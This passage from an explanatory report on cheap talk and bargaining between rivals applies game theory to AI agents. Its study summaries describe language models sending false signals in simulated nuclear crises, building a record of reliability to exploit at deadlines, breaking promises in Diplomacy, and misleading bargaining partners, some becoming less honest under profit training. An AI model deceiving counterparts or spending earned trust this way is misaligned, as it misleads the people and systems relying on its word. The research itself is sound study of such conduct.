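For this to work, a claim of strength has to carry a real risk that no bargaining will follow. In the running example, a weak B gains by bluffing whenever A believes the bluff more than one time in seven, so a weak B would be honest only if the claim led to war at least six times in seven.

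A has no reason to keep that risk so high. If only strong Bs claimed to be strong, A would believe the claim and settle for 20 rather than fight for 10. Weak Bs would expect this and make the claim too. A mediator who controlled what followed each report might be able to keep the risk high, but A cannot do so alone.

### A reputation for honesty

Fearon allows a further exception for rivals that expect to meet often in similar disputes. Sartori (2002) developed a theory of diplomacy along these lines, in which a state tells the truth in one dispute so that others will believe it in later ones.

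Whether a weak B would give up the 60 it could gain by lying depends on how much it values future disputes. Suppose the dispute recurs indefinitely, B is equally likely to be strong or weak each time, and each dispute counts δ times as much to B as the one before it. If B is honest and A believes it, B gets 80 when strong and 20 when weak, an average of 50.

B's loss from lying depends on how A responds when it finds out. If A merely stops believing B and goes back to the even split, B gets 70 from fighting when it is strong and 50 from settling when it is weak. The average is 60, which is more than B got by being honest. Being believed leaves a strong B only 10 better off and a weak B 30 worse off, so in this example B does better without a reputation for honesty, and the threat of losing it does not deter B from lying.

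A would have to respond more harshly. Suppose it stops meeting B halfway and offers only 10 in every later dispute. B then gets 70 when it is strong and 10 when it is weak, which averages 40. A loses nothing by carrying out this threat, because it still averages 50, as it does with an honest B. Lying now lowers B's average by 10 in every later dispute, for a total loss of 10(δ + δ² + …) = 10δ/(1 − δ). This matches or exceeds the immediate gain of 60 if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

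The calculation assumes that A always discovers the lie, which is unlikely when a settlement leaves the claim untested. If A discovers one lie in four, perhaps through spies or a later war, δ has to be at least 0.96.

B's strength must also change from one dispute to the next. If B expected to stay weak, it would have little reason to protect its reputation for honesty, because A would learn from an exposed lie only what an honest B would have admitted anyway. An AI agent that could return under a new name after each lie would have even less reason to do so.

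Historical evidence suggests that words alone rarely build such a reputation. Tingley and Walter (2011) report in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* that Sartori's later study of militarised disputes between 1816 and 1993 found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting only if the speaker had already done much to build its credibility through the costly use of force.

### Threats that provoke, and claims that trade one issue for another

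Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a threatened state that can do more than concede or refuse. It can, for instance, adopt policies that drain the threatening state's resources. Even a purely verbal threat can then provoke a response that hurts the state that made it. A state that cares little about the issue would rather avoid this, so the listener can learn something about the speaker's intentions from a threat. In Trager's simulations, this kind of communication makes conflict less likely.

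Trager finds that wars can occur because resolved states choose not to reveal their intentions, even though they could and doing so would prevent the war. If B is strong but hides its strength so that A won't prepare for war, it is in much the same position.

Provocation works less well as a test of strength. In the running example, a strong B gains only 10 from being believed, since it would get 70 by fighting, while a weak B gains 60. If the response to a claim of strength hurt both types equally, any response severe enough to deter the weak B from claiming strength would also deter the strong one.

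When two issues are in dispute, a speaker can credibly say which matters more to it. Suppose A and B dispute two provinces, each worth 50 to A. One is worth 60 to B and the other 40, but only B knows which is which. Splitting both provinces evenly would give each side 50. If B truthfully says it cares more about the northern province and A lets B have it, B gets 60 and A still gets 50. A can believe the claim because B has to give up one province to get the other, so naming the wrong one would leave B with only 40.

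A salesman can use the same method. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller only wants to make a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from general praise of the goods. But the seller can truthfully say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky warns that this honesty may be fragile. The seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so a slight preference of his own, such as a higher profit on one of them, could decide what he says.

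Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* finds that in a dispute over two issues, whether a claim with nothing behind it carries information depends largely on whether the threatened state seems likely to concede on one issue, both or neither. If it might concede on both, the state making the threat is tempted to claim that both are vital.

Claims of this kind reveal what B wants but not how likely it is to win. B could in principle say whether its army or its navy was stronger, but A could use the answer to decide where to attack. A would also still not know B's overall strength, which determines the settlement.

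### Several informed speakers

A might also ask a third party that knows B's strength, such as a neighbour of B with its own interests. Wolitzky shows that two biased speakers will both tell the truth if the listener can respond to any disagreement between them in a way that both dislike. But this fails if the speakers are strongly biased, the question has only one dimension, and each speaker may occasionally be mistaken. The listener then has to treat a disagreement as a possible honest error and can no longer punish both speakers for it. The first two conditions hold for A, because a rival is strongly biased and overall strength has only one dimension.

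Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a human user, Alice, who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the systems' goals comes close to Alice's own: for some non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c, the sum of the systems' weighted payoffs wᵢUᵢ, plus c, must lie within a small ε of Alice's payoff, whatever she does and whatever the facts are. In their example, a doctor consults several medical systems whose goals all include patients' recovery, but each favours a different manufacturer's drugs. Taken together, the commercial biases cancel out and leave the shared aim.

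Under this condition, if a single perfectly aligned system could lead Alice to her best decision, she can also reach it in every equilibrium among the misaligned ones. If she tests all the systems first and then uses only the best, she does about as well as with an aligned one, without any further assumption about how the information is distributed. The paper also tests the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, first with an original prompt that stood for the human and then with up to 100 reworded versions that stood for imperfect AI systems. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions came substantially closer to the original than any single version.

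Two rivals are unlikely to meet this condition. Every medical system in the example gives some weight to the patient's interests. But if B wants concessions from A, and B's neighbour wants the two to fight, neither gives any weight to A's interests. And in many disputes, only B knows how strong it is.

In this model, each designer also commits beforehand to a rule for what its system will say, for example by fixing the system's weights and deploying it. In the running example, suppose A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and B can commit, before learning its own type, to say "80%" whenever it is strong and one time in three when it is weak. The claim then raises A's belief that B is strong to exactly 75%, which is just enough for A to offer 70. A strong B accepts, so there is no war, and B's average payoff rises from 40 to 50 while A's stays at 50. Without the commitment, B would also say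 "80%" every time it learned it was weak.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports that experimental subjects responded to this kind of commitment broadly as the theory predicts, although some did not. The difficulty for rival AI agents would be showing that they actually follow the rule the other side has seen.

### Strength is harder to talk about than resolve

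Most of these exceptions work better for resolve than for strength, partly because a bluff about resolve usually gains less. The table compares the running example with a case where only B knows whether fighting would cost it 10 or 30. The last two rows give the smallest risk of war, and the smallest weight on the next dispute, that would keep B honest.

| | Bluff about resolve | Bluff about strength |
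|---|---|---|
| B's gain if A believes it | 10 | 60 |
| Risk of war after the claim | 1/3 | 6/7 |
| Weight on the next dispute (δ) | 2/3 | 6/7 |

The weight on the future again depends on the assumption that A discovers every lie and responds with the take-it-or-leave-it offer that suits it best. Lies about resolve are also easier to discover than lies about strength. If B threatens to fight over an island and then gives way when A lands there, everyone can see the threat was empty, but only a war would show that B had overstated its chances of winning. Resolve also tends to vary from one issue to another, whereas an army that is weak this year will probably still be weak next year. This variation allows B to say what it cares about most and gives it a reason to protect its reputation for the next dispute.

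### How people respond to cheap talk

Experiments only partly support the theory. Tingley and Walter had students play a game in which a defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger chose whether to enter, and the defender chose whether to fight an entrant. One defender in three was strong and did better by fighting. A weak defender earned 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting, but could gain by fighting early because later challengers saw how it had treated earlier ones. The students played the sequence five times without messages. The defenders then had to tell each challenger whether they would fight. No other challenger saw the message, and the defender met each challenger only once in a sequence, so breaking a promise to fight carried no penalty.

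In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat. Defenders did threaten in 91% of cases, but only 38% of first challengers entered after a threat, compared with 83% without messages. Weak defenders were also 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first challenger when they could send messages, though with 16 defenders this result is only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

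After the second challenger, threats from defenders with no record of backing down no longer deterred entry, apparently because challengers could now look at what the defender had done. The rounds without messages always came first, so some of the difference may reflect practice, although behaviour changed little over those five rounds. In theory, the first challengers should have stayed out even without messages, because weak defenders had good reason to fight early, so the threats brought the students closer to the predicted behaviour. Tingley and Walter suggest that making a threat shows that a defender understands the game.

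Their experiment tested threats to fight, which concern resolve. Two earlier experiments that they summarise come closer to testing claims about strength. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs bargain over a sum whose size only one of the two knew, and letting them talk made little difference. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) let people make claims about what they would get if bargaining failed, which is the role war value plays between rivals. Lying improved people's results at first but hurt them in later rounds with the same partner.

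People also tend to be more honest than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2024) compared numerical messages with free text in a game of the kind Crawford and Sobel analysed. Speakers exaggerated in both formats but still conveyed more information than they would in equilibrium, possibly because some people dislike lying. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats this dislike as a cost that places a message between cheap talk and hard evidence. Software agents may not behave the same way, so they have to be tested separately. Rivals also cannot rely much on people's honesty, because in earlier experiments of this kind people conveyed less information the more their interests diverged.

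## Do language-model agents bluff, and do their rivals believe them?

Researchers have begun to run such tests on agents built from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

### A nuclear crisis with signals and actions

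Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear forces and the other had the larger army. In each turn, both sides chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

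Each turn, the model first reflected on the situation and rated its rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next action, and finally chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model would do, but the action did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only in the next turn, along with the action the other had taken. A false signal therefore came too late to mislead the rival about that turn, but it went into a record the rival could consult later. The record covered the last five turns, and the worst breaches stayed in it longer.

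The table gives the main results. An action matches a signal if it lies within 50 points of it on the scale.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went beyond the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Rivals rated its recent signals "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |
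| Rivals rated them "not credible" | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Average error when forecasting its rival | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

GPT-5.2 was more likely to do less than it had announced, which is a bluff in the ordinary sense, while Claude was more likely to do more. Claude's behaviour also changed with the stakes. Below 200 points, 84% of its actions matched the signal, but 70% of those between 200 and 500 points and 60% of those above 500 went beyond it. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later.

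The uneven scale probably accounts for some of the contrast. A formal protest has a value of 3 and a border incursion 50, so a model that announced the first and carried out the second would still count as having matched its signal. Neighbouring nuclear options are mostly 100 points or more apart, so going one step too far counts as a mismatch. The percentages also group Claude's turns by what it did, not by what it announced, so a rival couldn't use them to judge how far to trust a mild signal. Random accidents, which Payne included to imitate the confusion of war, raised some nuclear-level actions by up to three steps. These accidents may have added a few mismatches, but their probability was only 5% to 15% per action, too low to explain most of them.

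### How far rivals believed the signals

The models' ratings of one another roughly matched their past behavior. Gemini's signals were the least reliable, and its rivals were the least likely to trust them. But Payne finds that Claude's opponents failed to adjust to its habit of going further than it had signaled when the stakes were high, even though the record they saw contained the evidence.

The forecasts are a better test of belief than the ratings because they concern what the rival would do next. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, with almost no bias. GPT-5.2's were 43 points too low on average, so its rivals tended to escalate further than it forecast, while Gemini's were 55 points too high. On this scale, 85 points is less than the gap between most neighboring nuclear options, but it is most of the distance from a formal protest to all-out conventional war. In 11%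 of GPT-5.2's forecasts, 8% of Gemini's and 6% of Claude's, the rival went at least 200 points further than forecast.

The models could also make conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", which the rival could read before its next move. Payne counted 285 of these threats, and the rival de-escalated in the following turn in 27% of cases. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made only 34. Their rivals de-escalated at similar rates, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude. Actions at the nuclear level worked no better than threats in the short run, with rivals de-escalating 25% of the time.

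When an accident escalated a side's action beyond what it had chosen, only that side knew it was an accident, and the prompts invited the model to consider saying so. No model did, and rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An explanation might not have helped, since a deliberate aggressor would also have had good reason to claim an accident.

### Restraint before a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with a deadline.

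In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for a mineral deposit that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. Before the last turn, Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals for five turns in a row, and forecast another conventional assault. GPT-5.2, which was behind, wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline. It took GPT-5.2's failure to act on a recent nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities with a strategic strike, which was enough to win.

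Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of its government. GPT-5.2 had a history of threatening more than it did, and on turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but fought only with conventional forces. Gemini relied on that history and forecast a conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's signal for that turn had announced exactly those strikes, but it arrived too late for Gemini to correct its forecast.

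In Payne's fourth example, Gemini noted in its reasoning that repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but it still forecast only a nuclear threat. The outcome was again all-out nuclear war. This case is weaker because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which an accident then escalated.

### A record of reliability can be spent

A reputation supports honesty only while the speaker expects future disputes. On the last turn before a deadline, a good record of honesty is useful only for surprising a rival. Claude behaved similarly in a game without a deadline. On turn 40, the last one the rules allowed, it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened GPT-5.2's cities.

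In the running example, B could build such a record while giving up little. (These figures are simple arithmetic, not Payne's.) Suppose B first faces some small disputes, each with a prize of 10 and fighting costs of 1, and then the usual one with a prize of 100. In a small dispute, B gets 5 on average if it is honest and A believes it, and 6 if A ignores what it says, so B loses 1 each time by being honest. In the large dispute, whatever its true strength, B gets 80 by claiming to be strong if A believes the claim, and an average of 60 if A ignores it. B's reputation is then worth 20. If there are fewer than 20 small disputes, B gains by telling the truth in all of them and then claiming to be strong in the large one.

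A rival that saw the large dispute coming should stop relying on its opponent's record at that point. The models in Payne's games knew when the deadline was and still forecast restraint. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built its reputation in order to exploit it or simply changed its behaviour when the deadline approached. Either way, its behaviour with many turns left gave its rival a poor guide to what it would do at the deadline.

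A study of Werewolf, a party game in which some players lie about their hidden roles, points to the same danger. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) finds that language models can be too ready to believe speakers they already trust. It warns that someone could win an agent's trust and then feed it misleading content.

### What the crisis games leave open

In Payne's games, each side signaled its intended actions, not its chances of winning. Each side also received a running estimate of both sides' forces, so neither could hide much of its strength. The results are therefore much more relevant to resolve than to capability. False signals were also easy to expose, because the rival saw the true action one turn later.

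Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few to establish differences between models with much confidence. In some scenarios with deadlines, the models were also told that an enemy was about to launch a first strike or overthrow their government, which could have caused the escalation even without a deadline. Payne replies that each model's behaviour was consistent across scenarios, but concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of these threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which may behave differently.

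The instructions may also have encouraged deception. They required a separate signal and action, which suggests that the two might differ, and described one leader as cunning and unpredictable. Payne points out, though, that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive habits in either role. There is also some evidence from Diplomacy, a board game about the conquest of Europe in which players negotiate freely and then submit their moves at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) followed one player, France, through eight games for each model tested, and used a language model to identify the promises France made. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Some promises may have been broken because of muddled planning or a changed position on the board rather than an intention to deceive.

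### Exaggeration that a listener can undo

A claim about a number, such as a chance of winning, is closer to Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the speaker knows the true figure and wants the listener to act on a somewhat higher one. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the speaker's position and collected 39,569 messages. The true figure lay between 0 and 1, and the speaker wanted the listener to act on a figure higher by a bias b, which ranged from 0 to 0.12.

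In theory, a speaker with a bias of 0.12 can credibly report only which of two intervals contains the figure. The models instead stated the true figure plus their bias. At the smallest positive bias, 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At a bias of 0.12, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

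This exaggeration gained the speakers nothing, because the listener subtracted it. The listener was a statistical procedure rather than another language model, and it was fitted to the messages and the true figures, so it could learn exactly how much to subtract. A rival could do this only if it had a record of past claims and of the speaker's true strength when it made them. A speaker that expected a standard discount like this one could also exaggerate more to offset it.

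Both parties would benefit if the models kept failing to play strategically. In the same game, simple arithmetic gives a speaker with a bias of 0.12 an average loss of about 0.014 when the listener recovers the truth, and about 0.050 in the most informative equilibrium. But the models may not stay this transparent. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the models that reason at length before answering named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did. The reasoning models could evidently play the strategic game but did not do so unprompted. The speakers' bias was also far smaller than a weak B's.

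### Bargaining over private prices

Interests are more sharply opposed when a buyer and a seller haggle. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over everyday goods such as rice and soap, in 320 trials per model. Each side had a limit price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In some trials, one side knew both limits while the other knew only the range in which its opponent's limit lay. Each side sent a message and an offer every round, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two.

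GPT-5.2, one of the five bargaining models, also judged the conversations, scoring honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. The side that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, meaning it usually misled without lying outright. One seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, somewhere between weighing claims critically and tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, most credulity scores fell to between 1.4 and 1.9, so the models discounted what they heard more heavily when they were also hiding their own limits.

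Despite their credulity scores, uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%. They should have done badly if they had believed the misleading claims and acted on them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to the uninformed side opening with ambitious offers and the informed side giving way. The misleading claims seem to have had little effect on the price, though the experiment doesn't show how the informed agents would have done if they had been honest. A bad deal wouldn't always prove that an agent had been fooled, either. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, even though it knew its own value or cost.

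Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with profit as the only reward made it better at bargaining and less honest. Trained buyers scored 0.35 lower for honesty and trained sellers up to 0.72 lower, while prices moved strongly in their favour. In one case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so an untrained buyer lost money by trading. When a model was trained to play both roles, its offers became more aggressive but its messages stayed bland, which suggests that a rival would learn little by watching for suspicious language.

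An agent's opening offer can also reveal its private information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers were either a high type, which ordered more, or a low type, which could hope for better terms. High-type buyers tried to pass for the low type in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-type buyers tried to pass for the high type in 1.3%. But when buyers moved first, their opening offers still revealed their type. The two types asked for different amounts, as theory predicts for this game, with high types asking for about 78 units and low types for about 42.

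These private prices resemble resolve more than strength, because a seller's limit doesn't affect what the buyer would get elsewhere. None of the bargaining experiments tests a claim like B's.

### Discounting true claims as well

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, looked more closely at the listener. A sender described something, such as a job applicant or a used car, and a receiver tried to work out its true qualities. The sender gained if the receiver overestimated some of those qualities. In most of the games the receiver could check certain claims, but one variant removed all checks and made claims free, leaving only cheap talk.

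In that variant, the sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, invented and exaggerated much more. The receiver, GPT-5-mini, became more suspicious and assumed the worst about whatever the sender left out. This did not make its estimates as accurate as they were with checks, partly because it doubted honest claims too. Even in the main games, where checks were available, GPT-5-mini departed from the sender's claims on 56% of the qualities, weighted by importance, including 22% where the claim was true. A strong B that truthfully gave its chances as 80% would be worse off with a listener like this.

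An agent that bluffs well may be easy to bluff, since skill at misleading others did not come with skill at detecting deception. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders and one of the worst receivers, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver and one of the weakest senders. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes a similar imbalance in earlier studies of hidden-role games, where models that reason at length often deceived well but were worse at detecting deception.

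## Can a mediator, a scoring rule or a bet make rivals report honestly?

Rivals who doubt every claim they hear treat honest speakers and liars alike. They could instead change the rules of the exchange, for example by reporting their strength to a mediator who decides what happens next, or by agreeing to pay for forecasts that prove wrong. There are endless possible rules, but a theorem from economics can be used to work out what the best of them could achieve without examining each one.

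### Honest reports as a test of every procedure

By the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson published in 1979, two sides can achieve any equilibrium outcome of a negotiation through a protocol where each side reports its type and has no reason to lie. A protocol is incentive compatible if neither side can gain by misreporting its type, whatever that type is.

Suppose B hands its bargaining to a clerk. B tells the clerk whether it is strong or weak, and the clerk makes the threats, offers and concessions that B would have made itself. If a weak B could do better by telling the clerk it was strong, it could also have done better in the original negotiation by acting like a strong B, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

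Fey and Ramsay illustrate this in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* with two countries, each of which has either low or high costs of fighting. The first always makes a challenge. The second resists only if its costs are low, and the first then fights only if its own costs are low. A mediator could instead ask both countries for their costs and announce the same outcome. They go to war if both have low costs, the first backs down if only the second has low costs, and the second surrenders if its costs are high. Neither country would gain by misreporting.

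The principle implies that if no incentive-compatible protocol can avoid war altogether, no negotiation can either, however many rounds of talks it includes. This limit applies to reports that nobody can check, so it might not hold for a protocol that allows evidence to be inspected.

### The condition for avoiding war altogether

A protocol that never led to war would have to give both types of B the same average share. No such share exists in the running example, because a strong B demands 70 and A demands 40.

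The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let a strong B win with probability s, let m be B's average probability of winning across its types, and let V be the prize and c and d the costs of fighting for A and B. B's share must be at least sV − d. Terms that are the same for every type tell A nothing about B, so A's share must be at least (1 − m)V − c. Both fit into the prize only if

s − m ≤ (c + d)/V.

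Peace can therefore be guaranteed only if a strong B's chance of winning exceeds the average by no more than the total cost of war as a fraction of the prize. In the running example the difference is 0.3, which is above the limit of 0.2. (This section's figures for the running example are again simple arithmetic.) Peace is harder to guarantee when strong Bs are rare, because A then has more reason to expect an easy win. If only one B in ten were strong, the difference would be 0.54. If two in three were strong, the difference would be 0.2, and a fixed split of 30 for A and 70 for B would satisfy everyone.

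Fey and Ramsay prove the condition for disputes in which both sides have secrets about their strength. Before accepting, each side considers what the offer reveals about its opponent. If the costs of war are high enough to meet the condition, at least one procedure always keeps the peace, but not every procedure does. For example, if B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything between 20% and 80%, the best procedure avoids war once total costs reach 30% of the prize. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer from A avoids war only once total costs reach 60%.

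A third party could also make up the shortfall. In the running example, it could add 10 to the prize whenever the rivals settled, which would be enough to give B 70 and A 40 every time. The subsidy would cost 10 per dispute, the same amount the rivals lose on average when they fight half the time.

Fey and Ramsay's other results also hold for every bargaining procedure. When only resolve is secret, a more resolved type never does worse than a less resolved one, and its risk of war is never lower. When strength is secret, a stronger type also never does worse than a weaker one. If greater strength always improves the odds of winning, the weakest types never fight, those in the middle sometimes do, and the strongest always do, although any of these groups may be empty.

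### How much war the best protocol needs

Since the running example fails the condition, an honest protocol must sometimes send the rivals to war. It should do so only when B claims to be strong, because the threat of war is meant to deter false claims. Let w be the chance of war after such a claim. The protocol sets w, though B could also choose to risk war on its own as a signal.

A strong B must get at least 70 in a settlement. A weak B that claimed to be strong would then get 70 if the two sides settled and 10 if they fought, an average of 70 − 60w, where w is the chance of a fight after B claims to be strong. A weak B will admit weakness only if doing so is worth at least as much. If the protocol gives each type of B the minimum, A gets an average of 30 − 20w against a strong B and 30 + 60w against a weak one. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A's overall average is 30 + 20w.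 A could get 40 by fighting, so it will join the protocol only if w is at least 1/2.

Under the best protocol, if B claims to be strong, the two sides go to war half the time and B otherwise gets 70. If B admits it is weak, it gets 40. The two sides fight in a quarter of disputes instead of half.

This works only if A commits to the protocol in advance. When B admits weakness, the protocol gives A 60, but A then knows it could get 70 by fighting. If A can still refuse, a weak B can get at most 30. For a weak B to do as well by being honest as by bluffing, 70 − 60w must then be no more than 30, so w must be at least 2/3, and the two sides fight in a third of disputes.

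| Arrangement | Strong B's share if it settles | Weak B's share | War after a claim of strength | War overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No believable report, even split | None, it fights | 50 | – | 1/2 |
| Midway settlements | 80 | 20 | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| Best terms, A may refuse | 70 | 30 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Best terms, both sides bound | 70 | 40 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Midway settlements require the most war to keep B honest because a weak B gains so much by bluffing. The other two protocols give a strong B just enough to keep it from fighting and give a weak B more for admitting its weakness.

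A may still not want to join. It gets 30 + 20w on average, which rises with the risk of war because the threat of war lets the protocol give a weak B less. If A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would get 50 on average by offering 10 and fighting every strong B. No protocol with less war can give A as much, so all the gains from peace would go to B.

### What a mediator gains by hiding a report

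A mediator can reduce the rate of war to a quarter even though A remains free to refuse. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) describes the method, which relies on the mediator hearing B's report in private and not passing it on exactly.

In the running example, the mediator would respond to a report of strength by tossing a coin. Depending on the toss, it would either propose 70 for B or quit, in which case the sides fight. If B reported weakness, the mediator would propose 30 for B three times in four and 70 once in four. In eight typical disputes, four with a strong B and four with a weak one, A would see the following:

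- two wars, both with a strong B
- three proposals of 70 for B, two of them with a strong B
- three proposals of 30 for B, all with a weak B

When the mediator proposes 70 for B, A can't tell which type it faces. Fighting would bring A 10 in two of the three cases and 70 in the third, an average of 30. The proposal also gives A 30, so A has no reason to refuse. If B is weak, it gets 40 on average by being honest and would also get 40 by claiming to be strong.

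B could not produce the same effect without a mediator by sometimes lying. A weak B gets 30 if it admits weakness, and it would sometimes be willing to do so only if claims of strength still led to war two thirds of the time. Every false claim would then add to the number of wars. The mediator avoids this because B tells it the truth and only A is left uncertain.

Hörner and colleagues study a dispute in which either side may be strong or weak. They compare a mediator with an arbitrator, who can enforce a settlement once both sides have agreed to take part, and find that the two prevent the same amount of war. The arbitrator forces a strong side to accept less than it could win from a weak opponent. The mediator can't do this, so it sometimes proposes an even split when a strong side meets a weak one, as it sometimes does when both sides are strong. A strong side offered half accepts because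 it doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces.

Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and a strong side fighting a weak one expects to get four fifths of what is left. By the formulas in *Mediation and Peace*, the best mediator would allow war in 14% of disputes. If the two sides instead told each other truthfully whether they were strong or weak, even the best arrangement would need war in 21%. The mediator's advantage disappears when strong sides are rare and war destroys fairly little of the prize.

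All this depends on the mediator being willing to quit. In the running example, the mediator quits only when B has said it is strong, so A then knows B's type and both sides would gain from settling. If they did settle, a weak B could claim strength without risk, so nobody would believe the claim. Hörner and colleagues accept that if mediators can't commit to quitting, mediation may do no better than direct talks. A software mediator running fixed code might follow such a rule more reliably than a diplomat, but it could not stop the two agents from reopening talks without a mediator.

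### When a mediator adds nothing

The benefit of keeping a rival's report confidential depends on what kind of information is private. Fey and Ramsay (2010) prove in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that if rivals are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting, a mediator who knows only what the rivals say can achieve nothing that direct talks could not. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences are and however often the mediator goes back and forth between the rivals.

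B's resolve (how costly it finds war), unlike its strength, doesn't affect what A would get from fighting. If A would accept a settlement without knowing B's costs, it would still prefer that settlement to war after learning them, so the mediator gains nothing by keeping A ignorant. The rivals also don't need a mediator to choose at random among settlements. Each can announce a random number between 0 and 1, and they can use the fractional part of the sum, which neither can bias alone.

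Whether the mediator controls the bargaining also matters. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the mediator only carries messages, and the rivals then bargain as they would have without one. Such a mediator would also fail in the running example if A made the final offer. A offers 70 only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to be strong, so the mediator's advice to offer 70 would have to follow reports of strength at least three times as often as reports of weakness. Every weak B would then report strength to improve its chance of being offered 70.

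Mediators can help if they have information of their own. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates drew on US intelligence and war games to show both governments what a war would cost them. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who passed on information but had no independent source had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This result fits their theorem but doesn't rule out the gain that Hörner and colleagues describe, which requires a mediator who proposes terms and is prepared to quit.

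Repeated meetings may also help parties who don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model parties who discover this only as the mediator goes back and forth. This procedure always allows an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. It would suit agents still working out their own interests, but B already knows how strong it is.

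### Paying for accuracy

A protocol could pay B for an accurate forecast instead of threatening war. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the forecast and what then happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment can do no better than report its true belief, and strictly proper if any other report would lower that expected payment.

The best-known example, the Brier score, gives B a penalty of K(f − o)², where K sets the scale. Here f is B's stated chance of winning, and o is 1 if B wins and 0 if it loses. If B's true chance is q, the average penalty is K(f − q)² + Kq(1 − q). B's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only if B is honest (f = q). A weak B that reports 80% instead of its true 20% raises its average penalty by 0.36K. If everyone always saw who would have won, a K of about 167 would be enough to cancel the 60 that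 B gains by lying.

But rivals that settle never learn who would have won, so a lie that leads to a settlement also prevents the fight that would expose it. B then pays no penalty, however large K is, so the penalty can't deter B from telling that lie.

The rivals could agree to leave a small chance, say 1%, that the fight happens anyway. A weak B that lies then gains 60 in the other 99% of cases, or 59.4 on average. The average extra penalty is 0.01 × 0.36K, so K has to be 16,500 to offset that gain.

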